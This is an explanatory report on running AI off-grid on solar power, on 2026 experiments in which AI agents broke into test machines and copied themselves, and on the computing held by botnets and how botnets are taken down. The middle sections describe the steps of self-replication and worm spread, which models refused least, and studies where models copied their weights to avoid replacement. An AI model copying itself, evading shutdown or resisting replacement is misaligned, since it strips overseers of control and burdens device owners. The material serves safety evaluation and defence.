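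Idle time can cancel the energy saving. The laptop in Tummalapalli and colleagues' test draws about 15 watts when idle, or 360 Wh a day, while ten long answers together use about 1.5 Wh. A computer left on all day in case a question comes up therefore uses nearly all its energy while idle.

When a model needs a dedicated graphics card and serves only one user, a data center uses far less energy per answer than a home computer. With 64 requests at once, a home computer's RTX 5090 uses about as much energy per token as an H100, though the two cards ran different models. Smaller hardware runs out of memory before it can handle that many requests. In *Toward Sustainability-Aware LLM Inference on Edge Clusters*, Rajashekar, Sharghivand and colleagues (2025) got the best trade-off with four prompts at a time on machines with 8 and 16 GB of memory.

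### Sizing a solar-powered cluster

A group that wants to run AI without the grid has to care about total energy, not just energy per token. Suppose it owns a computer with four gaming cards that draw 350 watts each, plus 300 watts for everything else. Running flat out all day, it uses:

(4 × 350 + 300) watts × 24 hours = 40.8 kWh

The output of solar panels depends on the site. Engineers measure daily sunlight in peak sun hours, the number of hours of full-strength sunlight (1,000 watts per square meter) that would deliver the same energy the site receives in a day. PVWatts, a free calculator from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, and PVGIS, the European Commission's equivalent, estimate sunlight and panel output for each month at a chosen location.

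Some of the panels' output never reaches the computer. PVWatts by default subtracts 14% for dirt, wiring, shade and similar losses, and another 4% for the inverter, which turns the panels' direct current into household current. Storing energy in a battery and taking it out again loses perhaps 10% of what passes through. Together with losses from heat, this leaves about 75%. At a site with 4.5 peak sun hours, the group needs:

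40.8 kWh / (4.5 hours × 0.75) = 12 kW of panels

The panels produce little power for about 16 hours a day, so the battery must store 27 kWh to supply 1.7 kW for that long. Running for two days without sun takes about 82 kWh.

In a northern winter with one peak sun hour a day, roughly what northern Germany gets in December, the same computer needs 54 kW of panels. The table shows the same calculation for a 200-watt desktop with shared memory. The areas are based on modern panels that produce about 220 watts per square meter in full sun.

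| | Four-card computer, 1,700 W | Shared-memory desktop, 200 W |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per day | 41 kWh | 4.8 kWh |
| Panels at 4.5 peak sun hours | 12 kW (55 m²) | 1.4 kW (6.5 m²) |
| Panels at 1 peak sun hour | 54 kW (250 m²) | 6.4 kW (29 m²) |
| Battery for 16 dark hours | 27 kWh | 3.2 kWh |
| Battery for two sunless days | 82 kWh | 9.6 kWh |

At the northern site, the four-card computer needs solar panels with a total area of nearly a tennis court. The array takes up several times that much ground because the winter sun is low and the rows must be spaced far enough apart to avoid each other's long shadows. At the sunny site, ground equal to twice the panel area is usually enough. The desktop needs three or four ordinary panels there.

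### What the calculation leaves out

The 12 kW array can run the four-card computer all year only in places such as southern Arizona, where even December averages at least 4.5 peak sun hours a day. Much of the eastern United States averages about 4.5 over the year but closer to three in December, when the computer would need an 18 kW array.

The 12 kW array also produces only as much energy as the computer uses, so after two sunless days empty the battery, it never refills. A 15 kW array would produce about 10 kWh extra each day and refill the battery in eight days.

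In a hot place, the computer also needs cooling. All 1.7 kW it draws becomes heat, and an air conditioner might use another 0.6 kW to remove it. Running the air conditioner all the time would raise the size of the solar array from 12 to about 16 kW. In a cold place, the heat can keep the batteries warm, which is useful because the usual lithium iron phosphate batteries can't safely charge below freezing.

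In June, the northern array sized for the worst month would produce about five times what the computer uses, so most of its output would be wasted. A group could instead keep the 12 kW array and run the four cards for about five hours a day in December. The same array would run the 200-watt desktop all day, even in winter. A diesel generator could power the larger computer for the remaining hours, using roughly 13 liters a day, but the group would then depend on fuel deliveries.

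### Prices and lifetimes

Prices differ a lot between countries. People who do the work themselves might pay about $1 per watt for panels, frames, wiring and inverter, and $200 per kWh for batteries. At those prices, the four-card computer's solar system with two days of storage would cost about $28,000 at the sunny site and $71,000 at the northern one. The desktop's would cost about $3,300 and $8,300. An American installer might charge three times as much per watt.

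Running the four-card computer on solar power is a poor way to save money. At the $0.12 per kWh that Knoop and Holtmann use for American businesses, grid power for the computer costs about $1,800 a year, so the system for a sunny site takes about 16 years to pay for itself. In return for the extra money, the group gets power that no utility can cut off.

Panels usually last 25 years or more and lose about half a percent of their output each year. Inverters tend to last 10 to 15 years. Makers often rate lithium iron phosphate batteries for about 6,000 full cycles, which is 16 years of nightly use, but they also age when idle, so 10 to 15 years is more realistic. An 82 kWh battery wears more slowly than a 27 kWh one because a normal night uses only a third of its capacity. The group will probably replace the battery and the inverter once during the life of the panels.

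### What each machine could run

Four cards with 24 GB each have 96 GB of memory in total. The group could put a separate 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B on each card. By the bandwidth rule, each copy could generate at most about 59 tokens a second for one user, though perhaps 30 to 35 in practice. The group could instead split Qwen3-235B-A22B across all four cards. A 3-bit copy would leave little memory for long tasks and run at perhaps 60 tokens a second, half its theoretical limit.

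Output is much higher when each card handles several requests at once. At the 3.1 joules per token that Knoop and Holtmann measured for Gemma 3 27B, 1,400 watts of graphics cards would generate about 450 tokens a second, or 29 million words a day. Their card was newer than most 350-watt models, so actual output is likely to be lower. The same 41 kWh would power about 170,000 median Gemini prompts, based on Google's 2025 figure for energy per prompt.

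The 200-watt desktop can hold larger models if it has enough memory. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) describes a test in which a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory ran compressed copies of three very large open models while drawing about 140 watts. The models had to work out diagrams of cause and effect from text. Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, took 150 seconds per question and got 76% right, compared with 83 to 89% for three commercial cloud models. The other two open models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, were slower and less accurate than Kimi K2.5.

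Kimi K2.5 used 5.9 Wh per question on the Mac, compared with an estimated 1.6 Wh in the cloud. The cloud estimate assumes about 7 joules per token, far more than Verma measured for batched models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the true gap may be wider. The gap hardly matters to a solar-powered group, because three or four panels at a sunny site could power the Mac for about 570 such questions a day. For one person or a small office, the Mac is a better use of limited sunlight than four gaming cards, but the cards are better for a group that runs dozens of agents at once.

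At the other extreme, the Raspberry Pi with its Hailo chip generates 6.9 tokens a second, running a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. Even if it draws 5 watts, a 36-watt panel and a small battery would keep it running at the sunny site, where it would produce about 450,000 words a day.

### Running only by day

A group that can wait for daylight does not need a large battery. Running the four cards for eight hours a day takes 13.6 kWh, which requires about 4 kW of panels, a third of the full array, and a small battery for passing clouds. At the same prices, this would cost about $5,000. It would also produce a third of the output, so the panels would cost the same per token and the saving per token would come from the smaller battery.

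This suits work such as summarizing an archive, which can stop at dusk and resume in the morning. In the early morning and late afternoon, when the panels produce less, the group can switch off two of the cards or lower their power limits.

*Decentralized LLM Inference over Edge Networks with Energy Harvesting* (2024) describes a similar idea for many small devices that share one model, as in Petals. Several devices with batteries and solar panels store copies of each part of the model. When a device's battery falls to a set level, it stops taking work, and others with the same part take over until it recharges to a higher level. If all the devices are under the same clouds, though, their batteries run low at the same time.

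Solar-powered servers have run for years on a much smaller scale. Since 2018, Low-tech Magazine, a website about simple technology, has run a version of its site on a small computer in Barcelona with a single solar panel and a battery. Its owners accept that it goes offline after long spells of bad weather. Serving a web page takes far less energy than generating an answer with a language model, but both involve the same tradeoff between battery size and time online, because covering the few cloudiest days of the year takes much more battery than covering the rest.

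### What the cluster still needs

A downloaded model can answer questions without an internet connection. The group needs a connection to fetch newer models, let an agent search the web or serve people elsewhere. At a remote site, this usually requires a satellite terminal, which can draw around 75 watts. That adds little to the four-card computer's power use but raises the 200-watt desktop's by more than a third. The satellite company can also end the service.

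The group also needs spare parts. Fans, power supplies and drives fail more often than chips, and a shelf of spares can last several years. A dead graphics card is harder to replace if factories have stopped selling them.

A solar-powered cluster also needs someone on site to maintain it. Dust builds up on panels in dry places, and snow covers them in the north when the days are shortest. Batteries need a dry room at a moderate temperature, and a tripped breaker can stop the system until a person resets it. For a household, this is a few hours of work a month. An AI agent trying to keep such a cluster running without its owners' help would have to persuade or pay someone to do this work.

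## Tests of AI agents that copy themselves to other machines

When an AI agent installs itself on other people's computers, the owners pay for the electricity and repair the hardware. In 2026, three research groups tested whether agents can spread this way on machines the groups controlled. Agents often succeeded when the targets were poorly protected and at least some machines had a powerful graphics chip. The evidence that AI could spread among television boxes alone is much weaker.

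### Early tests

To copy itself, an agent has to get into another machine, move the model's weights there, install the software that runs the model, and start a copy that can do the same. The early tests left out the break-in or scored the steps separately.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced in December 2024 that two open-weight models had copied themselves. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a response to their paper, accepts that the models copied their weights and software and adjusted when something went wrong, but notes that this fell short of METR's threshold for autonomous replication. In 2025 Pan and colleagues, from the same group, gave an agent running a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model direct access to the target machine. The agent succeeded in 70% of attempts, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*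 (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

UK AISI's 2025 benchmark RepliBench splits self-replication into 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover obtaining resources and a model's weights, installing copies on new machines, and keeping them running for long periods. The best models of the time were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies and keep them running. UK AISI concluded that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication yet but were improving rapidly. In a blog post about the results, it also warned that a model could succeed at every part and still fail to combine them.

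### Palisade Research's weak servers

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the steps together in more than 1,000 experiments, published in May 2026. In the main experiments, an agent started on one machine with instructions to take over a second machine on an isolated network and copy itself there. Each target had one easily exploited security flaw and no added defenses. A run counted as a success if the copied model answered a request.

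The three smaller Qwen models each ran on one Nvidia A100, a data-center chip with 80 GB of memory, and the largest ran on two H100s. The Claude and GPT models run only on their developers' servers, so those agents couldn't copy their own weights and copied the largest Qwen model instead.

| Model directing the copying | Runs | Refused | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
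| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

The 33% rate for Qwen3.6-27B comes from only 48 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 47%. The improvement between the two 35-billion-parameter models could be due to chance. The rise from 6% to 81% between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, released nine months apart, is far too large to be due to chance.

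Breaking in was often easier than the steps that followed. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs it did not refuse, but the helper agent it started found the model files it was supposed to copy in only 26%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gained full control in 81% of runs and produced a working copy in 13%. Better-protected machines would presumably be harder to break into, which would lower the overall success rates.

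Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. In most of these tests, their own software started each new round, and the largest Qwen model succeeded in 9% of second-round runs and 6% of third-round runs. In a separate demonstration, they started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented machine in Canada, and did not intervene again. It copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. They then stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

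The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. At a success rate of 33% per step, about one attempt in 27 would complete three steps in a row. The researchers also set up each machine so that the agent knew where to find its next target, and all four machines had data-center chips.

Home connections would slow the copying. At 16 bits per weight, Qwen3.6-27B takes up 54 GB, and sending it over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take six hours. A 4-bit copy would take an hour and a half. In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of open models, without anyone suggesting it. This avoids the slow upload, but Hugging Face could block the download.

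Security experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably attract attention. This applies less to the 27-billion-parameter model, which is smaller, especially on a home network that nobody monitors. One of the experts was more worried about human attackers using AI than about AI systems moving around the internet by themselves.

### A week on a network of 33 machines

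Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a worm on a more varied network. The researchers, mostly from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Cambridge, built an isolated network of 33 Linux, Windows and internet-of-things machines with security weaknesses common in company networks. The worm used an open-weight model that fits on a single graphics chip, and it ran for seven days without human help in each of 15 trials.

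On average, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies in a trial averaged about five generations, with a maximum of seven. The worm also got into machines through three weaknesses made public after the model's training ended, using security notices that it read during the trial.

The worm started on one machine and reached 20.4 others in a week, equivalent to doubling about every 1.6 days. It may have spread faster early on, because it had fewer machines left to infect toward the end. It would probably spread more slowly on a network where most machines had no known weakness.

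Most small devices on such a network can't run a useful model. When the worm reached one, it installed its agent software there and sent questions that needed a model to an infected machine with a graphics chip. The worm could then use the small device to attack more machines. The figure of 20.4 machines therefore counts copies of the agent, many of which had no model of their own.

Guan and colleagues argue that the worm has no single point of control, because every suitable machine it captures can host another copy of the model. This is true once it has captured several such machines, but if defenders found and cleaned every machine with a graphics chip, the worm's other copies would have nothing to direct them. A typical home might have only one such machine, a gaming computer, and many homes don't have one.

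The worm's success also depended heavily on the software around the model. Guan and colleagues say that small models reason well enough for these attacks but lack technical knowledge, which the worm's software supplied as needed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, says the worm also had ready-made tools for copying itself and succeeded at that step 88% of the time. These tools may explain why it copied itself much more reliably than Palisade's Qwen agents, which had to work out how to copy themselves.

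Clark estimates that the worm completed a full attack, from finding a weakness to installing a copy, about 37% of the time. It reached more than 37% of the machines, presumably because it had a week to try again.

### Anthropic's tests on small devices

Zhou and Freeman's October 2026 tests are the most relevant to household hardware. The researchers ran a model across 15 television boxes that they had set up by hand, and also tested whether an agent could install a model on unfamiliar devices. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese account of the research, explains that installation matters because people who install models on their own computers often lose hours to missing drivers and incompatible software.

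A nine-billion-parameter Qwen model got another small model, Llama 3.1-8B, running on eight of nine types of hardware, including a Mac, a PC with a gaming graphics card and a small Nvidia board. The Qwen agent read the error messages and installed what was missing.

Written notes from earlier attempts helped. When an agent got stuck, a new one took over with its predecessor's notes on what had gone wrong. 华尔街见闻 reports that the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in the next five, without additional training of the model. Access to advice from the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did not help, because the small model could not work out what to ask.

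The researchers tested whether a worm could spread across eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall. They started it on one machine and instructed it to find the others and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole process. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. With so few trials, its true rate of complete success could be anywhere from about 40% to 95%.

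GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1-8B on the devices, while GLM-5.2 itself stayed on a separate server. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread, even if every device had a working model. At 4 bits, Llama 3.1-8B needs about 4.5 GB of memory, more than a $55 television box has, so the imitation devices probably had more memory than the real boxes.

The test devices let the agent in without a login. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. The tests therefore measured how well an agent could install software and keep track of a long task, but showed little about how often it could get into real devices.

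### The forecast for small models

Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that models with up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate. They think self-replicating AI built on such models could follow soon after.

Palisade's results make the forecast more plausible. Qwen3.6-27B is within the size limit, and it had already copied its own weights to another machine and started a working copy there without a larger model directing it. It did so on servers with data-center chips, where the usual software for running models works well. Doing the same on small Android devices is harder. But the remaining obstacles seem to be handling difficult hardware and working reliably over many steps, and models tend to improve at both as they get better at programming.

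A direct check would repeat the eight-device test with a model of at most 30 billion parameters as the controlling model. To show that the AI could work without a server, that model would also have to run on the devices it had infected.

This second condition is much harder to meet on cheap hardware. A 30-billion-parameter model takes 15 GB of memory at 4 bits, so it could direct a worm from a gaming computer but not from a single TV box. The models that fit on one cheap device are far less reliable. Saxton gave a one-billion-parameter model three rules and a list of three household devices it was allowed to control. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

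Several boxes can share a larger model, but then the worm has to capture a whole group of boxes to add another copy of the model. If an agent needs 50,000 tokens to set up a box, Anthropic's 15 boxes would take a day and a half to generate them. Capturing 15 more boxes one at a time would take about three weeks. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, which is possible on such hardware only if the group can work on many boxes at once or needs far fewer tokens for each.

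A worm that also infected gaming computers could spread faster. It would resemble the one Guan and colleagues tested, in which weak devices relied on a smaller number of strong ones.

### The dispute over the Anthropic post

Nolan reports three complaints from Gregory Kurtzer, the Rocky Linux founder who said the experiment "was engineered to succeed": the researchers' own software launched the agents, the instructions told them to spread, and the target machines required no login. Kurtzer concluded that the test showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency.

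The two sides agree on most of the facts. Zhou and Freeman call their result an upper bound on real-world success because the machines had no login. They also disclose that the directing model ran on another server, and Saxton quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The two sides disagree mostly about whether results with these limits justify a warning that small models may be months away from spreading across household devices.

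The complaint about hacking is correct for this test, but it matters less given the other two. Palisade's agents and the Toronto worm had to find and exploit weaknesses, even if the researchers had chosen easy ones. Those results are evidence that AI agents can break into badly secured machines.

The location of the directing model is a more serious problem for Anthropic's headline, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. Zhou and Freeman did not show a model running on cheap devices and copying itself to more of them, so for that step the headline depends on the forecast and the qualifier "may".

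Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, took a milder view and called the post a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. That seems a reasonable use of it. Five trials on imitation devices can't show how soon a real worm will appear, but they provide a baseline for testing newer models.

### Ability and inclination

In the 2026 tests, the researchers told the agents to spread, so the tests measured only whether the agents could copy themselves, not whether they would try to on their own. Kurtzer's remark about the lack of agency is correct in this sense.

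Air and colleagues mention two studies of models' inclination to copy themselves. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a cluster of machines and put them under operational pressure, and more than half of the models tried to copy themselves. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. Both studies used situations designed to elicit this behavior, so the results don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

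In Palisade's tests, many models refused the instruction to break into a machine and copy themselves. GPT-5.4 refused in 56% of its runs and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 62%. A person who wants to release a worm can choose a model that refuses less often, such as Qwen3.6-27B, which refused in 19% of its runs and was the most successful of the open models.

Whether an AI is inclined to copy itself therefore matters mainly in the scenarios of Karnofsky and METR, where AI systems act against everyone's wishes or keep going after their developer has lost control. If a criminal starts the worm deliberately, the AI only has to follow instructions. Guan and colleagues point out that the criminal can run an open-weight model on captured machines, so no AI company could cut off the service.

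Developers and researchers differ over how much weight to give the ability itself. Anthropic's safety policy once listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. The 2026 version dropped it from that list, and OpenAI's policy no longer makes releases depend on it, according to Air and colleagues. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, still includes self-replication among the five risks it assesses.

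### Whether the copies would last

To outlast a cleanup, each copy of a worm has to make more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. If a copy makes *a* attempts in its lifetime and a share *s* of them succeed, the number of new copies per old copy is:

*R* = *a* × *s*

As with a disease, the worm spreads if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it stays below 1. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33%, each copy would need to make just over three attempts to push *R* above 1. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded against ordinary machines, each copy would need more than a hundred. Palisade's chain took about 54 minutes per step, so a hundred consecutive attempts at that pace would take nearly four days.

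None of the three groups measured success rates on randomly chosen home devices, which would be illegal to attack without permission. It is also unknown how long a copy would survive. Palisade stopped its chain after three steps, and the Toronto trials ended after a week. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding and built in features to contain it, so an attacker's version might last longer. Defenders could make break-ins rarer or find copies sooner. 华尔街见闻 mentions an example of each: Britain's ban on weak default passwords in connected devices, and internet providers that notice when a television box starts moving gigabytes of data.

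## How much computing hijacked home devices hold and how botnets are shut down

Criminals already control millions of television boxes, routers and cameras. They mostly use these devices to flood websites with traffic, or rent them to people who want to appear to be browsing from someone's home. Anyone who wanted to run AI on hijacked hardware could start with one of these botnets.

### Three recent botnets

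Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime, estimated in October 2025 that the Aisuru botnet contained at least 700,000 devices, mainly home routers and security cameras. Kimwolf, which the Chinese security laboratory XLab links to the same operators, consists mostly of off-brand Android television boxes, the kind Anthropic's researchers bought for their 15-box experiment. XLab counted 1.83 million internet addresses on Kimwolf's busiest day in December 2025, and the security firm Synthient soon afterwards estimated that it contained about two million devices.

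BadBox 2.0 is larger still. In a July 2025 lawsuit, Google said the botnet had infected more than 10 million devices, including television boxes, tablets and projectors. Many were cheap products that left the factory with the malware already installed.

### Why the counts overstate the computing

Researchers often count internet addresses because they can't see the devices themselves, and a home's address can change from one day to the next. In 2009 researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took control of a botnet called Torpig for ten days. They saw about 1.25 million addresses but only about 183,000 infected machines, which they could count because the malware sent an identifier for each one. Counting addresses can also give too low a number, since several infected devices in one home usually share an address.

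Most of the devices also have too little memory to run a language model. A home router or camera typically has well under 1 GB, so nearly all of Aisuru is useless for this purpose. Television boxes have more, but many of the cheapest have 1 or 2 GB, less than the 4 GB in the boxes used in Anthropic's experiment.

Owners also unplug their boxes or switch them off at night, and botnets compete for the same devices. In August 2025 American prosecutors charged a man with running Rapper Bot, another botnet of routers and cameras. According to Krebs, Aisuru's operators quickly took over many of the devices that Rapper Bot had lost. Adding up the sizes of several botnets can therefore count the same device more than once.

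### Anthropic's estimate for two million boxes

Zhou and Freeman extrapolated from their 15 boxes to a botnet the size of Kimwolf, according to 华尔街见闻. Two million devices in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model. If each group is as fast as the one they built:

133,000 copies × 0.39 tokens per second ≈ 52,000 tokens per second

But 华尔街见闻 gives a total of 80,000 tokens a second and equates it with about 40 H100s. That would require 0.6 tokens a second from each group, 50% more than the measured speed. The article reports both speeds without explaining the difference. The higher one may be based on better software, somewhat faster devices or more than one conversation per group, but the measured speed gives a total of only 52,000 tokens a second.

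The number of simultaneous conversations matters much more. With 15 in progress, each group could in principle approach six tokens a second, and the whole botnet about 780,000.

The figure of 40 H100s also depends on how well a data center uses its chips. It implies 2,000 tokens a second per H100, but Verma got nearly 17,700 from one H100 running an eight-billion-parameter model for many users. At that rate, three H100s could produce 52,000 tokens a second, and 44 could produce 780,000. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but the whole botnet's output would roughly match that of somewhere between a single server and a few racks.

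Allowing for unusable devices makes the total smaller. Suppose that half of the two million are separate boxes switched on at a given moment, and that half of those have 4 GB of memory. That leaves 500,000 boxes in 33,000 groups, which together produce 13,000 tokens a second at the measured speed. If each box is also available only 95% of the time, a group without spares is complete 46% of the time, and the total falls to about 6,000 tokens a second. Both fractions are guesses, but any realistic correction would lower the total.

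Unplugging any one box would affect the box's own group, but it would make no difference to such a network as a whole, as 华尔街见闻 writes.

### Compared with the world's AI chips

In July 2026, Epoch AI counted about 12 million H100-equivalents at very large sites, or 27% of the world total, which implies a total of about 44 million. Forty H100s are less than a millionth of that. Amazon's New Carlisle site alone has about 17,500 times as many as those forty.

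The botnet's output would also be worth little at today's prices. At 52,000 tokens a second, the botnet would generate about 4.5 billion tokens a day. Verma's lowest cost for an H100 was $0.06 per million tokens, so a customer could get that much text from a data center for about $270. If running the model adds just one watt to each box's power draw, the two million owners together would pay about $8,000 a day for the electricity.

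Criminals have used hijacked computers for work that earns less than the electricity costs, because the computers' owners pay the bill. A botnet called ZeroAccess controlled about 1.9 million hijacked PCs and used some of them to mine Bitcoin. In 2013 the security company Symantec estimated that mining on all of them would use about $560,000 worth of electricity a day and earn the operators about $2,000. The operators stopped mining that year but kept using the botnet for fraudulent clicks on advertisements.

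If data centers closed, tokens would become scarcer and the same output would be worth more. At 500 words each, 4.5 billion tokens a day is nearly seven million answers, though each would take almost half an hour to arrive. That would be too slow for chatting, but the volume could be enough for a large campaign of fraudulent messages.

### Gaming computers lent by their owners

People could also lend their own computers to a shared AI network. Gaming PCs are the best candidates, and there are many of them. Valve, the company behind the game store Steam, reported 132 million monthly users in 2021. A typical gaming card does perhaps a twentieth of an H100's arithmetic. If every one of those users had such a card and lent it around the clock, the total would be:

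132 million ÷ 20 = 6.6 million H100-equivalents

That is about 15% of the world's stock of AI computing, an upper bound that no real network would come near. Most of these cards have 12 GB of memory or less, so they would have to run small models or split larger ones over slow connections. Perhaps 2% of Steam users have a card with 24 GB or more, enough for a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B. Those 2.6 million cards are faster, at about a sixth of an H100 each, and together equal roughly 440,000 H100s. That is 1% of the world's stock, but thousands of times the computing in a botnet of television boxes.

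Folding@home, a research project begun at Stanford University in 2000, gives an idea of how many owners might take part. Volunteers' computers simulate how proteins move. In early 2020 the project turned to the coronavirus, and the number of active devices grew from about 30,000 to more than a million within months. The project's scientists estimated that at its peak it performed about 10¹⁸ operations a second, more than any supercomputer of the time. About 280,000 graphics cards were running simulations at that point.

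If the same number of people lent 24 GB cards today, they would supply about 47,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.1% of the world's stock. Fewer people may volunteer now, because in 2020 millions were at home and the cause was popular, and even then participation fell after the first wave. Lending a 350-watt card all day also uses 8.4 kWh, which adds up to more than $40 a month for an American household.

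Protein simulations suit volunteers' computers better than large language models do, because Folding@home can split them into pieces that run separately. The project still needed central servers to hand out the pieces and collect the results. In March 2020, so many people joined that the servers could not keep up, and many volunteers' computers sat idle.

### How defenders take a botnet down

In a centrally controlled botnet, each hijacked device regularly contacts a control server, which the criminals own or rent, for instructions. Police can seize the server, or a court can order the company that registered its web address to hand the address over. Defenders then point the address at their own server, known as a sinkhole, which receives the devices' messages but sends no commands. A sinkhole also lets defenders count the infected devices and identify their internet providers.

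Internet providers can also block traffic to the control servers. Lumen, an American company that runs part of the internet's backbone, said in January 2026 that it had blocked more than 550 control servers belonging to the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets since October 2025. A provider can do this within hours and without a court order, but only on its own network.

These steps leave the malware on the devices. Providers can warn customers, but many customers do nothing. A court can also authorize the police to send the devices a command that deletes the malware, though the order covers only devices within the court's jurisdiction. Because such an order lets a government change people's property without asking them first, American warrants have limited what the FBI may do to the devices and required it to try to notify the owners.

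A peer-to-peer botnet is harder to take over than a centrally controlled one because its machines pass orders to one another and there may be no server to seize. Defenders have to map the network by posing as members, then get the infected machines to connect to the defenders' computers instead of each other. In 2013, Christian Rossow and colleagues studied 11 active peer-to-peer botnets and judged many of them far more resilient than centrally controlled ones.

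Botnet control servers usually sit in ordinary data centers. If all data centers closed, not only those used for AI, most centrally controlled botnets would stop receiving orders from their operators. A hijacked AI network would then have to work more like a peer-to-peer botnet.

### What takedowns have achieved

In June 2014, police and security companies from more than ten countries jointly took control of GameOver Zeus, one of the botnets in Rossow's study. It was a peer-to-peer network of 500,000 to a million Windows computers, and its operators had stolen more than $100 million from bank accounts. Researchers had earlier tried and failed to shut it down. Six weeks after the takeover, the US Justice Department told a court that nearly all the active machines were contacting only the government's substitute server. The number of infected computers had fallen by just 31%, so most owners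 had still not removed the malware.

Emotet's operators controlled it centrally, through several layers of servers. The FBI counted 1.6 million infected computers over the nine months before January 2021, when police in eight countries seized hundreds of the servers. German police used the seized servers to send out an update that deleted the malware from infected machines that April. But police had not caught all of its developers, and in November 2021 Emotet came back with the help of another botnet. By March 2022 Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines, under a tenth of the FBI's total.

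The cleanup of PlugX shows that deleting malware can take much longer than cutting it off from its operators. PlugX is spying software that the Justice Department attributes to hackers working for the Chinese government. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over the internet address of an abandoned control server for $7. About 2.5 million internet addresses contacted the server over six months, though only 90,000 to 100,000 did so on a typical day. French police then organized a cleanup with other countries. By January 2025, more than 15 months after Sekoia gained control, the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers in the United States under a series of court orders.

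Another group of Chinese state hackers disguised attacks on American infrastructure by using the KV botnet, which consisted mostly of old routers that their makers no longer updated. The Justice Department announced in January 2024 that the FBI had deleted the malware from hundreds of routers in the United States. The FBI also changed a setting to keep the hackers out, but restarting a router undid the change. Within days of the first deletions, Lumen saw the hackers try to get back into about 2,100 routers. That attempt largely failed, but the hackers had used a second part of the network, the JDY cluster, to look for new targets, and it partly returned in 2026.

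Kimwolf's operators recovered much faster. According to XLab, someone took down their control addresses at least three times in December 2025. Benjamin Brundage, the founder of Synthient, told Krebs that after one takedown attempt the botnet went from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days. If "almost nothing" means 10,000 devices, the botnet doubled about every six hours. Zhou and Freeman expect an AI worm to take days to double, partly because it has to set up a model on each kind of hardware. Defenders would therefore have more time after a partial takedown.

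In January 2026 Google and its partners disrupted IPIDEA, a business that sold access to home internet connections. IPIDEA had enabled much of Kimwolf's growth and made its regrowth possible. Brundage said Kimwolf had lost more than 600,000 devices by early February. In March, American, Canadian and German authorities seized servers and web addresses belonging to Aisuru, Kimwolf and two similar botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices. The seizures cut the operators off from the infected boxes but did not repair them, and many will never get a security update.

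### Central control and peer-to-peer control

The table compares how long some well-known botnets ran before the action that did them the most damage.

| Botnet | Control | Started | Main takedown | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rustock | Central | 2006 | March 2011 | Did not return; infections fell by more than half in three months |
| Emotet | Central | 2014 | January 2021 | Returned after ten months, much smaller |
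| Kelihos | Partly peer-to-peer | 2010 | September 2011 | Returned repeatedly until police arrested its operator in April 2017 |
| GameOver Zeus | Peer-to-peer | 2011 | June 2014 | A small version without the peer-to-peer network appeared within weeks |
| ZeroAccess | Peer-to-peer | 2011 | December 2013 | Returned in 2014 and 2015, much smaller |
| Mozi | Peer-to-peer | 2019 | August 2023 | Did not return |

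The three fully peer-to-peer botnets ran for about two to four years before their takedowns, compared with about five for Rustock and seven for Emotet. But these six famous cases are a poor sample, because police choose the botnets that do the most harm, and a small or quiet one may run for years without being targeted. Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet dating from the 2000s, was still active more than a decade later.

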